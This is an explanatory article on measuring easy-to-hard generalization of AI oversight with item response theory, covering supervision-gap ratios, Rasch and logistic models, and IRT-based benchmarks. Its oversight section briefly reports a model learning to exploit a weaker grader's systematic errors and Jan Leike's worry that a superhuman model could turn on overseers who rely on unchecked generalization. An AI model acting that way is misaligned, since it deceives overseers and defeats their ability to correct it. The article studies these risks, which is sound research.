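# Measuring easy-to-hard generalization of oversight with item response theory

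## The question: does supervision on easy tasks carry over to hard ones?

Easy-to-hard generalization is how well an AI system performs on hard tasks when people have supervised it only on easy ones. It matters for AI safety because people check easy work more reliably than hard work, and developers train their systems largely through such checks. Measuring it requires a defensible way to tell which tasks are harder and by how much. One candidate is item response theory, the statistical method behind many educational tests. It estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together from a table of right and wrong answers.

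### The oversight problem

Oversight means judging a system's outputs and using those judgments to train or correct it. Suppose a schoolteacher oversees a system that answers physics questions. She can mark school physics but not research physics, where two contradictory answers about a superconductor may look equally good to her. The system will have to answer both kinds of question, but its only reliable corrections will come from the school questions.

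*Core Views on AI Safety*, a position statement by the AI developer Anthropic, gives an example from chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice has great trouble spotting a grandmaster's. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives a more practical example. If a future model writes a million lines of very complicated code, human reviewers cannot reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

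The teacher could mark the research answers anyway, as best she can, but she would then reward whatever looks right to her. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes a student who takes tests written by a less intelligent teacher, and who may learn to write answers that earn high grades even when he knows they are flawed. Random marking errors are a smaller worry because they partly cancel out over many examples, but a capable model can learn the pattern in systematic errors.

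Scalable oversight is the search for oversight that keeps working as AI systems grow more capable. In much of this work, researchers try to improve the judging, for instance by splitting a hard task into parts that a person can check, or by giving the judge an AI assistant. Easy-to-hard generalization instead has the supervisor judge only the tasks she can judge well, in the hope that the training carries over to harder ones.

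A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for some task, which changes its internal parameters. In-context learning leaves the parameters unchanged. The user puts a few worked examples into the prompt, and the model follows their pattern. A reward model learns from people's judgments to score answers, and developers then use its scores in place of those judgments to train another model. A model's zero-shot score is its score on a task before any training or worked examples for that task.

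### Easy training, hard test

An item is one scored question or task. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, define easy-to-hard generalization as performance on hard test items after training only on easy ones. Training here includes in-context learning as well as fine-tuning, and difficulty is tied to people's ability to label an item correctly. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, ask whether people can limit their supervision to easier tasks and still get a model that excels at harder ones. The skill that carries over can be evaluating answers rather than solving problems. Sun and colleagues train a reward model on easy problems and use it to score attempts at hard ones, reasoning that evaluating an answer is easier than producing it.

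Weak-to-strong generalization is closely related to easy-to-hard generalization and easy to confuse with it. In the weak-to-strong case, a weak overseer labels every item, including the hard ones, and a stronger model trains on those labels even though some are wrong. In the easy-to-hard case, the labels are correct but the test questions are harder than the training questions. Burns and colleagues, who mainly study the weak-to-strong case, say it is unclear which is more relevant.

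Nobody can run the easy-to-hard test on the tasks that motivate it. Checking whether the system answers research physics questions correctly requires knowing the answers, and if someone knows them, the questions are no longer beyond oversight. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes the general point that we can't directly measure generalization to the true task without a way to evaluate performance on it. Hase and colleagues accept the same limit and test only on questions that people have already labelled reliably.

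Experimenters therefore use hard items with known answers as a stand-in. They withhold those answers when training the model on easy items, then use them to score its work on the hard ones. In the physics example, the teacher trains the system on school questions and a professor with an answer key marks the university ones. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of such items: tasks that an expert can judge and a non-expert cannot, and finished research that came out after the model's training data ends.

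In these experiments, "hard" means hard for a particular overseer, and someone else has the correct answers. Applying the results to questions that nobody can label is an extrapolation. Jan Leike, a co-author of the weak-to-strong paper, calls it a "leap of faith on generalization" in the essay *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, and says he is not a fan. He worries that a superhuman model would probably understand when its overseers were taking the leap, which makes that a natural moment for it to turn on them. No difficulty scale removes this worry, but a good one could at least show how far transfer held in the cases that someone could check, and how much harder the real tasks are.

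### Teaching a skill and bringing one out

If the system gets better at university physics after training on school physics, it may have learned some physics from that training. Or it may have already learned the physics in pretraining, from textbooks and online forums, and the school questions only got it to give correct answers instead of merely plausible ones. Researchers call this second case elicitation.

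The case for optimism about oversight mostly depends on elicitation, which means drawing out what a model already knows. Burns and colleagues argue that a weak supervisor does not need to teach a strong model anything new, because a model that can write complicated code should already have some grasp of whether the code follows the instructions. Hase and colleagues interpret their results the same way, and explicitly do not conclude that models learn entirely new skills from easy examples.

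Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to make the boundary precise. They start from a common form of training, which rewards good answers and penalizes drift away from the original model. Write $p_0$ for the original model's probabilities, $q$ for those after ideal training, $R$ for the reward and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. For any two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same question,

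$$\ln\frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \ln\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the original model is 50 times as likely to give a certain wrong answer as the right one, so the first term is about −3.9. If the right answer earns one more unit of reward and $\beta$ is 0.25, the second term is 4, and the right answer becomes slightly more likely than the wrong one. The test score jumps, although the model could already produce that answer before training. If the wrong answer instead starts out a billion times as likely, the first term is about −20.7, and the same training leaves the right answer far less likely than the wrong one.

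Li and Liu define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviors it can practically produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. They call training elicitation if it shifts probability within this set, and creation if it changes the set itself. They acknowledge that the concept is diagnostic and that there is no unique way to estimate the set. A language model assigns some tiny probability to almost every string, so the definition depends heavily on what counts as "practically" producing a behavior.

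Accuracy does not distinguish the two cases, because both can start from the same zero-shot score and raise it, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They propose measuring how much information the model takes in during training. For each training example, they count the bits the model needs to encode the correct label just before it trains on that example, then subtract the bits per label that the finished model needs on fresh questions. The measure is the sum of these differences.

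Take multiple-choice questions with four options. A model that guesses evenly needs 2 bits per label. Suppose the finished model needs 0.5. If the whole drop comes after the first ten examples, the model has absorbed 10 × 1.5 = 15 bits. If it comes evenly over a thousand examples, the total is around 750. The scores before and after can be identical. Fifteen bits cannot hold much physics, so in the first case the physics was very likely there already. (Some of an early drop can also be the model learning the answer format, which Donoway and colleagues treat separately from gaining a capability.)

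Elicitation is a good result for an overseer, since she wants the system's best answer wherever it came from. But it limits what an experiment can support. Burns and colleagues warn of "pretraining leakage", where today's models were trained on a great deal of human work on the tasks that researchers test, which may make the skill artificially easy to elicit. University physics is in textbooks, so knowledge of it may be easier to elicit than knowledge of physics that no human has worked out.

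### The two standard ratios

Raw accuracy on hard items is difficult to interpret without knowing what the model could do beforehand and what good supervision would have achieved. Two ratios supply that context. Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR), from Hase and colleagues, is

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{zero-shot}}{\text{hard} - \text{zero-shot}}.$$

All three numbers are scores on hard items. "Easy" is the model's score after training on easy items, and "hard" is its score after training on hard items with correct labels. Suppose the physics system gets 40% of the university questions right zero-shot, 47% after training on school questions and 50% after training on university questions. Easy supervision gained 7 points and hard supervision gained 10, so the SGR is 70%. An SGR of 100% means easy training did as well as hard training, and 0% means easy training did not improve on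 the zero-shot score.

Burns and colleagues define the other one, performance gap recovered (PGR), for weak-to-strong experiments:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}.$$

It has the same shape and a different floor.

| | Floor | Result of interest | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGR | The model zero-shot | The same model after training on easy items | The same model after training on hard items |
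| PGR | The weak supervisor | The strong model after training on the weak supervisor's labels | The strong model after training on correct labels |

The choice of floor can change the conclusion. If the floor were the score of a weak supervisor that gets 30% of the university questions right, and the other two scores stayed the same, the result would be (47 − 30) / (50 − 30), or 85%. But the strong model could already get 10 of the 17 points in the numerator before any training. Hase and colleagues use the zero-shot score as the floor because an untrained strong model may be far better than a trained weak one. PGR is still used for the weak-to-strong problem, for example in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025).

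Neither SGR nor PGR is a percentage of a fixed quantity. SGR falls below zero if easy training does harm and rises above 100% if easy training beats hard training. It also hides the size of the gain. A floor of 40%, an easy-training score of 40.7% and a ceiling of 41% also give an SGR of 70%, but few people would base an oversight plan on a gain of 0.7 points. The ratio is meaningless when the floor is higher than the ceiling, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) marks PGR as invalid in that case. Sun and colleagues avoid both ratios because models trained only on easier problems sometimes did better than models trained on the full range.

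### What "hard" has to mean

Every number in the SGR formula depends on which items the experimenter classified as hard. If a coin toss decided, the "easy" and "hard" training sets would be random draws from the same pool. Training on either would help about equally, so the SGR would be near 100% even though the model had not generalized from easier items to harder ones. A difficulty scale that is only partly noise also pushes the SGR toward 100%. Burns and colleagues raise the possibility that noise in one of their own difficulty measures made generalization look better than it was.

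A difficulty scale can also mislead if it tracks a real property other than difficulty, such as subject matter. If the easy questions are mostly school biology and the hard ones mostly university physics, a low SGR may only show that biology questions are poor training for physics.

People and models often find different things hard, so *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) sorts earlier studies under the heading "Difficult for whom?" Its example is counting, which is easy for people but which language models can get wrong.

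A difficulty scale fit for this test therefore has to meet three demands:

- **It orders items for the overseer who matters.** For the physics teacher, items should sit higher on the scale as her marking gets less reliable. A scale built from models' failures might put a tedious counting exercise near the top, though she can mark it in seconds.
- **It measures one thing.** Moving up the scale should mean more difficulty, and not a change of subject, a longer question or an unfamiliar answer format.
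- **It stays put when the respondents change.** Respondents are whoever answers the items, whether people or models. Suppose an item's difficulty is simply the share of some group of models that fail it. A stronger group will make every item look easier, and may also reorder the items or change the spacing between them. Two laboratories could then both report an SGR of 70% and be describing quite different gaps.

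## How item response theory places questions and test takers on one scale

The share of respondents who get an item right depends on both how hard the item is and how able the respondents are. Item response theory separates the two by giving every item and every respondent a position on a shared scale. The data are a table with a row for each respondent, a column for each item, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell for a right or wrong answer.

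Before item response theory, testers mostly compared people by their total scores. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) explains that totals work when everyone answers the same items, but less well, and sometimes not at all, when people answer different ones. *The Rasch Model Paradigm* (Briggs) describes how the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch met this problem when he evaluated special reading classes. The pupils took different tests before and after the classes, so subtracting one score from the other would not show how much they had improved. Rasch published his solution in 1960.

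### The Rasch model

In the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between the respondent's ability $\theta$ and the item's difficulty $b$:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

The probability of a correct answer, $P$, is 0.73 when ability is one unit above difficulty, 0.50 when the two are equal, and 0.12 when ability is two units below difficulty. An item's difficulty is therefore the ability at which a respondent has an even chance of getting it right.

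The unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds. Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - b.$$

One more logit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e$, or about 2.7, on every item.

A probability of 0.73 can mean that a person would succeed on 73% of independent attempts, or that 73% of people with her ability would succeed. Some language models, under certain settings, always give the same answer to the same question, so only the second reading makes sense for them.

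The model needs two assumptions to describe a whole table. The first is that a single ability accounts for each respondent's answers. The second, called local independence, is that among respondents of equal ability, those who get one item right are no more likely than the others to get another right. Stanford University's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives questions about the same reading passage as an example of items that can violate local independence. Someone who misreads the passage may get all of them wrong.

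### Discrimination and guessing

All items in the Rasch model separate strong respondents from weak ones equally sharply. The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) gives each item its own discrimination, $a$:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

An ambiguously worded physics question would have a low $a$, because knowing more physics is little help in working out what the examiner meant.

Both formulas let the chance of success fall to almost zero for a weak enough respondent, which is wrong for multiple-choice questions. The three-parameter logistic model (3PL) adds a floor, $c$:

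$$P = c + (1-c)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

If respondents guess blindly among four options, $c$ is about 0.25. A respondent two logits below the item's difficulty then succeeds with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.12, or about 0.34, instead of 0.12.

| Ability minus difficulty | Rasch | 2PL with $a=2$ | 3PL with $a=1$, $c=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
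| −2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.34 |

The floor matters for overseers too. If the physics teacher only has to mark an answer right or wrong, she can be correct half the time by tossing a coin, so $c$ is about 0.5. In the 3PL, $b$ is the ability at which the chance of success is halfway between the floor and 1, and no longer the point of even odds.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Researchers can't observe abilities or difficulties directly, so they usually search for the values that make the actual table of answers most probable. In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) do this for the Rasch model by starting with every ability and difficulty at zero, which predicts a 50% chance of a right answer in every cell. If a respondent gets 8 of 10 items right, that is more than the predicted 5, so the respondent's ability estimate goes up a little. If only 3 of 10 respondents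 get an item right, that is fewer than the predicted 5, so the item's difficulty estimate goes up. They then recompute the predictions and repeat. At the solution, the expected number of right answers equals the actual number for every respondent and every item.

This method is called joint estimation. On a short test, errors in the estimated abilities are known to bias the estimated difficulties. Adding respondents does not remove the bias, because each one adds another unknown ability. Truong and Koyejo consider the bias small in practice for AI tests with more than about 100 questions.

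Two common alternatives are conditional and marginal estimation. Conditional estimation uses the probability of each pattern of answers given the total score. The abilities cancel out of this probability, but only in the Rasch model. Marginal estimation treats abilities as random draws from a population, usually with a bell-shaped distribution, and averages over them. It works for all three models.

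### The zero and the unit

The answers don't determine where zero is on the scale, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Briggs gives the example of a respondent whose log-odds on an item are 1.5. An ability of 2.0 and a difficulty of 0.5 would produce that value, but so would 3.5 and 2.0, or 0.5 and −1.0.

The unit is also a choice. In the 2PL, doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination changes no prediction. The Rasch model fixes the unit by setting the common discrimination to 1, but the size of that unit still depends on the questions. If one laboratory's questions all discriminate twice as sharply as another's, and both set the discrimination to 1, a logit at the first laboratory covers half as much ability as a logit at the second.

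The analyst has to pick a convention for fixing the scale. Users of the Rasch model tend to set the average item difficulty to 0, while users of the other models tend to give abilities an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Under the second convention, an ability of 0 means average among the respondents who took part. That average may be of some interest for schoolchildren, but *Item Response Theory for NLP* (Lalor, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes the notion of a population of AI systems as often too volatile or arbitrary.

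A difficulty of 2 therefore has no meaning on its own, and neither does the claim that one item is "twice as hard" as another. Two laboratories can compare their difficulties only if they link their scales, for example by including some of the same items in their tests.

The 3PL's parameters are also not always identifiable, even after the analyst has fixed the zero and the unit, as *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model* (2009) proves. A Rasch model and a 3PL could fit the same answers equally well and lead to very different interpretations.

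### Item information

An examiner learns almost nothing from watching a professor answer an easy school question, because the result was never in doubt. Item information measures how much an answer helps to pin down the respondent's ability. In the 2PL it is

$$I(\theta) = a^2P(1-P),$$

and in the Rasch model $a$ is 1. The Rasch value is highest, at 0.25, when ability equals difficulty. It falls to 0.20 when ability is one logit above difficulty and to about 0.10 when it is two logits below. Guessing lowers it further. With a floor of 0.25, the answer of a respondent two logits below the item carries only about 0.03, since a right answer may just be luck.

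Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. Twenty-five Rasch items whose difficulty equals the respondent's ability give a total information of 6.25 and a standard error of 0.4 logits.

The same formula gives the standard error of an item's difficulty when the respondents' abilities are known. With 100 respondents at the item's level, the standard error is 0.2 logits. If all 100 are four logits below it, the standard error rises to about 0.75. Hambleton (1994), in *Item Response Theory*, therefore warns against using a uniformly weak group to calibrate hard items. This is a problem for a test of oversight, where the interesting items are the ones most available respondents fail.

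### Why Rasch difficulty gives the same ranking as the pass rate

In the Rasch model, if every respondent has answered every item, knowing which respondents got an item right adds no information about its difficulty beyond how many did.

To see this, take one item and write $y_i = 1$ if respondent $i$ got it right and 0 otherwise. A right answer has probability $e^{\theta_i-b}/(1+e^{\theta_i-b})$, and a wrong one has probability $1/(1+e^{\theta_i-b})$. By local independence, the probability of the whole column is the product of these terms. Writing $t$ for the total number of right answers, the product is

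$$\frac{e^{\sum_i y_i\theta_i}\;e^{-tb}}{\prod_i\left(1+e^{\theta_i-b}\right)}.$$

The denominator is the same whatever the answers were. In the numerator, $b$ appears only together with $t$. Now compare two possible columns with the same total by dividing one probability by the other. Every term containing $b$ cancels. The ratio is the same for an easy item as for a hard one, so seeing one column rather than the other is no evidence about $b$. Statisticians call $t$ a sufficient statistic for $b$. (Truong and Koyejo give the matching proof for a respondent's total score and ability.)

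For example, suppose three respondents have abilities −1, 0 and 1. Only the strongest gets item X right, and only the weakest gets item Y right. Under the Rasch model, the pattern for Y is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times less probable than the pattern for X. Because this ratio is the same at every difficulty, the model gives X and Y the same difficulty. The odd pattern for Y may still be a reason to suspect that its answer key is wrong.

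The ranking follows from the estimation rule, which chooses $b$ so that the expected number of right answers equals the actual number:

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-b)}} = t.$$

The same respondents answered every item, so the abilities on the left side are the same for every item. The left side always falls as $b$ rises, so an item with more right answers must have a lower $b$, and two items with equal totals must have equal difficulties. Conditional and marginal estimation also preserve this order.

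On a complete table, the Rasch model ranks items no better than pass rates do. An experimenter who sorts the items into easy, medium and hard thirds will get the same thirds from either measure, and therefore the same training sets and the same Supervision Gap Recovered. The Rasch model also cannot rank the items that everyone fails. They tie as the hardest, with no finite difficulty estimate, because no finite $b$ brings the expected number of right answers to exactly zero.

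### What the model adds to a pass rate

Pass rates and difficulties can rank items differently when the table has gaps. If a group with ability 0 answers one item, a group with ability 2 answers another, and 60% of each group succeeds, the pass rates are equal but the difficulties are −0.41 and 1.59. To estimate these difficulties correctly, the analyst needs some overlap, such as other items that both groups answered. Without any overlap, the analyst cannot tell a strong group from an easy set of questions. Chen and colleagues compare the task to predicting how viewers would rate films they have not seen. The analyst has to assume some structure to fill in the empty cells, and here the item response model provides it.

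The model also gives distances. Here are the pass rates on four items for two groups, where everyone in a group has the same ability.

| Difficulty (logits) | Pass rate at ability 0 | Pass rate at ability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73% |
| 0.41 | 40% | 64% |
| 2.20 | 10% | 23% |
| 3.89 | 2% | 5% |

In the weaker group, the first two items are 10 points apart and the last two are 8 points apart, which looks like a similar step. In the stronger group the same steps are 9 points and 18 points. In logits they are 0.41 and 1.69 for both groups. The reason is that the respondent's ability cancels when one item's log-odds are subtracted from another's:

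$$(\theta-b_1)-(\theta-b_2)=b_2-b_1.$$

Rasch called this property specific objectivity. It meets the third demand on a difficulty scale, that the scale stay the same when the respondents change, but it holds only if the Rasch model is true of the items and respondents.

Fitting the model also produces a standard error for each question's estimated difficulty. A simple pass rate has a standard error too, but it reflects only chance variation in who was sampled and doesn't account for differences in ability between groups.

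Finally, the model makes testable predictions. Hambleton describes a simple check in which one estimates the question difficulties separately from a strong group and a weak group, then plots one set against the other. If the model holds, the points lie close to a straight line. Wide scatter means that the model is wrong or the estimates are poor. This check doesn't work on raw pass rates because they should differ between the groups anyway.

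### When the order depends on who answers

In the Rasch model, every item's curve of success probability against ability has the same shape, shifted left or right, so the curves never cross. In the 2PL model, curves can cross, as they do when item A has $a=2$ and $b=1$ and item B has $a=0.5$ and $b=0.5$.

| | Success on A | Success on B | Harder item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent with ability 0 | 0.12 | 0.44 | A |
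| Respondent with ability 3 | 0.98 | 0.78 | B |

The curves cross at an ability of about 1.17. A is harder below that ability, and B is harder above it. The difficulty parameter $b$ does not reflect the switch, because it only marks the ability at which a test taker has even odds of answering an item correctly, and that ability is higher for A. If the respondents all had an ability of 3, B would be the harder item by pass rate and A would be the harder item by $b$. Both rankings would be calculated correctly, but only pass rate depends on the respondents' abilities.

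### Discard the items or change the model?

Benjamin Wright, the leading American advocate of the Rasch model, objected to crossing curves in a 1992 debate with Ronald Hambleton. His example in Wright (1992), *IRT in the 1990s*, is a list of words for children to recognize. With parallel curves, "red" is easier than "away" and "away" is easier than "drink" for every child. With crossing curves, a first grader might find "red" the easiest word while a third grader finds it harder than "drink". Wright compares this to a ruler whose markings change with the person being measured.

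The Rasch school treats uneven discrimination as a sign of a biased item or a second ability, and guessing as a fault in the respondent. Its remedy is to remove items that do not fit, or in Wright's words, "data must fit, else get better data." Shaw (1991) goes further in *Descriptive IRT vs. Prescriptive Rasch*, arguing that the Rasch model should not be judged by its fit to any data set, because it is a definition of measurement.

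Hambleton thinks scientists should revise their models to fit the data, rather than delete items that don't fit the model. In over 250 mathematics items from a US national assessment, the Rasch model fitted worst for the items with unusually low or high discrimination, so a strict Rasch user would have to throw out some of the best questions. On a 75-item reading test from Maryland, the items on finding the main idea fitted worse than those in the other four content areas, so deleting them would have changed what the test measured. He also points out that the special properties of the Rasch model, such as the sufficiency of total scores, hold only when the model fits.

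Andrich, in *Controversy and the Rasch model*, suggests that the two sides hold incompatible paradigms in Thomas Kuhn's sense. Briggs connects the split to purpose. Those who choose the model to fit the data mostly want to rank and classify people, as in college admissions, while the Rasch school wants to measure how large a difference is, such as how much a pupil has improved.

The defence of the 2PL is weaker for a difficulty axis, which is unusual in that its purpose is to rank items instead of people. Crossing curves don't change the ranking of people, since a more able respondent still has a better chance on every item, but they make the ranking of items depend on the respondent's ability. Hambleton is right that any of these models has stable item parameters if it fits, but a stable $b$ does not guarantee that the same item is harder at every ability level.

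Discarding items narrows the scope of the result. If the experimenter removes long derivations from the physics test because they don't fit, the result no longer applies to long derivations, which may be exactly where the teacher needs help. Stanford University's chapter also notes that deleting enough items will almost always produce a good fit, even from noise. It describes a check that works with language models but not with people. The experimenter can ask a language model the same question many times, with settings that let its answers vary, and so estimate the probability in each cell of the table directly. She can then test whether any common curve, logistic or not, gives those probabilities as a function of ability minus difficulty alone. If none does, the items have no common unit of difficulty for those respondents.

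An experimenter who keeps the items and uses the 2PL should say whose difficulty the axis represents. For oversight, the natural choice is to rank items by the overseer's own chance of success. Item A is then harder than item B for an overseer with an ability of 0, but easier for one with an ability of 3. This ranking gives up a single scale for everyone, but it puts the items in the order that matters for that overseer.

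The choice of model matters less when the easy and hard groups are far apart. The curves for an item with $a=1$ and $b=-2$ and another with $a=1.5$ and $b=2$ cross only at an ability of 10, where success on both is practically certain. Everyone below that ability finds the second item harder. A comparison of two such groups can therefore remain valid even when items differ considerably in discrimination, but a claim that one group is exactly four logits harder than the other requires the Rasch model to hold.

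## What item response theory has been used for on machine-learning benchmarks

Machine-learning researchers have mostly used item response theory to compare models, either with fewer questions or across different tests. This also produces an estimate of each question's difficulty. A transfer experiment would depend on those estimates, which the researchers rarely had reason to check.

### From crowd workers to models

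*Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2016) brought the method to natural language processing. The task was to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Nearly 1,000 crowd workers answered each of two sets of 90 sentence pairs. All five earlier annotators had agreed on every label in the easier set, while only four of the five had agreed on each label in the harder set.

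The three kinds of label behaved like three separate abilities, so Lalor and colleagues built a separate scale for each and removed pairs that did not fit. They kept 76 of the easier pairs and 48 of the harder ones, removing every harder pair in which the second sentence follows from the first. They then placed a neural network on the human scales. Its accuracy on contradictions was 88% in the easier set and 79% in the harder one, but its estimated ability was similar in both, at 1.5 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average worker. On the easier "follows from" pairs, it was 96.5% accurate, but its estimated ability was slightly below the average worker's.

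Collecting a thousand human answers per question is a lot of work, and later projects mostly used models as the respondents. In *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021) analyzed 161 systems from the public leaderboard for SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark with 11,873 questions in its development set. Rankings of the systems from two separate samples of questions agreed better when they were based on estimated ability instead of accuracy. The advantage was modest, and largest for small samples. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021) covered 29 datasets with only 18 models as respondents. Even under the simple Rasch model, and with all 18 respondents' abilities equal to a question's difficulty, the standard error of the difficulty estimate would be about 0.47 logits. That may be precise enough for comparing whole datasets,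 but it is imprecise for sorting individual questions.

Item response theory is now part of ordinary evaluation tools. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) describes adaptive testing with the Rasch model inside HELM, a widely used framework for evaluating language models. *DualEval* (2026) puts questions with fixed answers on the same scale as comparisons of two models' responses to the same prompt.

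### Short tests

*metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) shortened six benchmarks that together contain 28,632 questions on subjects such as school science, arithmetic and common sense. Its data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that had recorded more than 5,000 models' answers to each question.

They began by dropping questions that more than 95% of models got right, questions on which models hardly differed, and questions unrelated to the total score. For each benchmark, they then drew thousands of random subsets and kept 350 questions that predicted the full score well. Finally, they fitted item response models to these and kept the questions that gave the most information across the range of abilities. That left 858 questions, 3% of the original total.

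A model's answers to the 858 questions predict its score on each full benchmark with a typical error of 1.24 percentage points, and its average over all six with an error of 0.58 points. Kipnis and colleagues measured these errors on models they had set aside before fitting anything, so the accuracy is not limited to the models used for fitting.

### Tests that adapt to the model

A fixed short test wastes questions, because those that separate weak models tell little about strong ones. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, choose different questions for each model:

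1. Fit a 2PL to the answers of many existing models, and from then on treat each question's difficulty and discrimination as known.
2. Estimate the new model's ability from its answers so far.
3. Calculate the information that each unused question would give at that ability, and ask the question with the most.
4. Repeat until the budget of questions runs out.

Suppose question X has a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0, and question Y has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 2. X gives 1.00 unit of information about a model with ability 0, and Y gives 0.10, by the formula $a^2P(1-P)$. For a model with ability 2, X gives 0.07 and Y gives 0.25. The weaker model therefore gets X and the stronger one gets Y. In practice, every model starts with the same question, and a model that answers correctly gets a harder one next.

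Hofmann and colleagues tested this on six language models during pretraining, using between 61 and 94 saved versions of each and the same six benchmarks as metabench. They calibrated the questions on 102 other models. They judged each method partly by its rank error, which is the average number of places it was off when it used a model's result on one benchmark to predict the model's rank on another benchmark of the same skill. They also measured how much the score fluctuated between consecutive saved versions, relative to its overall change.

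| Method | Rank error, 10 questions | Rank error, 100 questions | Rank error, 500 questions | Fluctuation, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random questions | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 | 19.8 |
| Estimated ability on random questions | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 17.8 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 6.1 |

With 100 questions, replacing accuracy with estimated ability accounts for most of the improvement in rank error, and choosing the questions adaptively accounts for most of the improvement in stability. Estimated ability from 50 adaptively chosen questions had a slightly lower rank error than accuracy on the full benchmarks (8.8 against 9.1). *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) also cuts the number of questions by up to 90% at the same precision.

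### Why a good ranking of models says little about the order of questions

These results show that the fitted difficulties and discriminations contain information about how able a model is, but a method can rank models well with poor difficulty estimates or none. In *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), random samples of 5% of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, ranked models nearly as the full benchmark did, with an average correlation of 0.93. tinyBenchmarks, a shortening method based on item response theory, averaged 0.90, a difference well within the noise. Kipnis and colleagues suspect that tinyBenchmarks fits its data badly, since it estimates up to 15 abilities per model from only 395 models. *DISCO* (2025) picks the questions on which models disagree most and predicts the full score directly from a model's outputs, without a difficulty scale. Its rank correlation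 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was 0.987, compared with 0.916 for accuracy on a random sample.

In Hofmann and colleagues' experiment, item response theory did much better than random sampling at predicting models' ranks on a different benchmark. Even there, they checked only the order of the models.

A ranking of models can be right while the order of the questions is wrong for every one of them. Take a physics test with 50 questions on mechanics and 50 on electricity, and four models from two developers:

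| | Mechanics | Electricity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A, weaker model | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Developer A, stronger model | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Developer B, weaker model | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Developer B, stronger model | 50% | 90% | 70% |

A short test with ten questions of each kind would, on average, predict all four totals correctly. But the two subjects have the same overall pass rate, 65%, so a single scale would give them about the same difficulty. Electricity is much harder than the other subject for A's models and much easier for B's. An experimenter who used this scale to pick easy training questions for one of A's models would pick many that are hard for that model.

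How much models agree on which questions are harder seems to depend on the benchmark. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compared which questions 20 models got right. On SQuAD, one common pattern accounted for about 68% of the variation, and results were similar for MMLU-Pro and LegalBench, which test professional and legal knowledge. No such pattern dominated on the mathematics benchmarks MathBench and Omni-MATH, or on SciCode, which tests scientific programming. The estimated correlations for those three benchmarks were also inconsistent with one another, so some of the apparent disagreement may be noise.

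Even if all models found the same questions hard, that wouldn't show whether training on the easy ones helps with the hard ones. Calibration compares models with each other and doesn't measure transfer, which is a change within one model. For example, children who are good at spelling may also tend to be good at algebra. A joint test could then place spelling and algebra questions on one scale, but that wouldn't mean spelling practice improves algebra.

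Hofmann and colleagues found such a case in Amber-6.7B, one of their six models, which gets worse on TruthfulQA during pretraining. When they tried a single scale for all six benchmarks, the model's estimated ability on TruthfulQA went up, because the scale gave most weight to the TruthfulQA questions that follow the general trend. They went back to a separate scale for each benchmark. In a transfer experiment, scoring the trained model by its position on a joint scale is therefore risky, because training on easy questions could damage one skill while the estimate still rises.

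### Joining benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of difficulty, so early language models score near zero on the hardest benchmarks and recent models score near the maximum on the oldest. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, addresses this by treating each benchmark as one item. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method, which uses the 2PL formula with a model's percentage score on a benchmark in place of the chance of a right answer. They call a model's ability its capability and a benchmark's discrimination its slope. The slope is low when a benchmark mixes very easy and very hard questions, because scores then rise slowly with capability.

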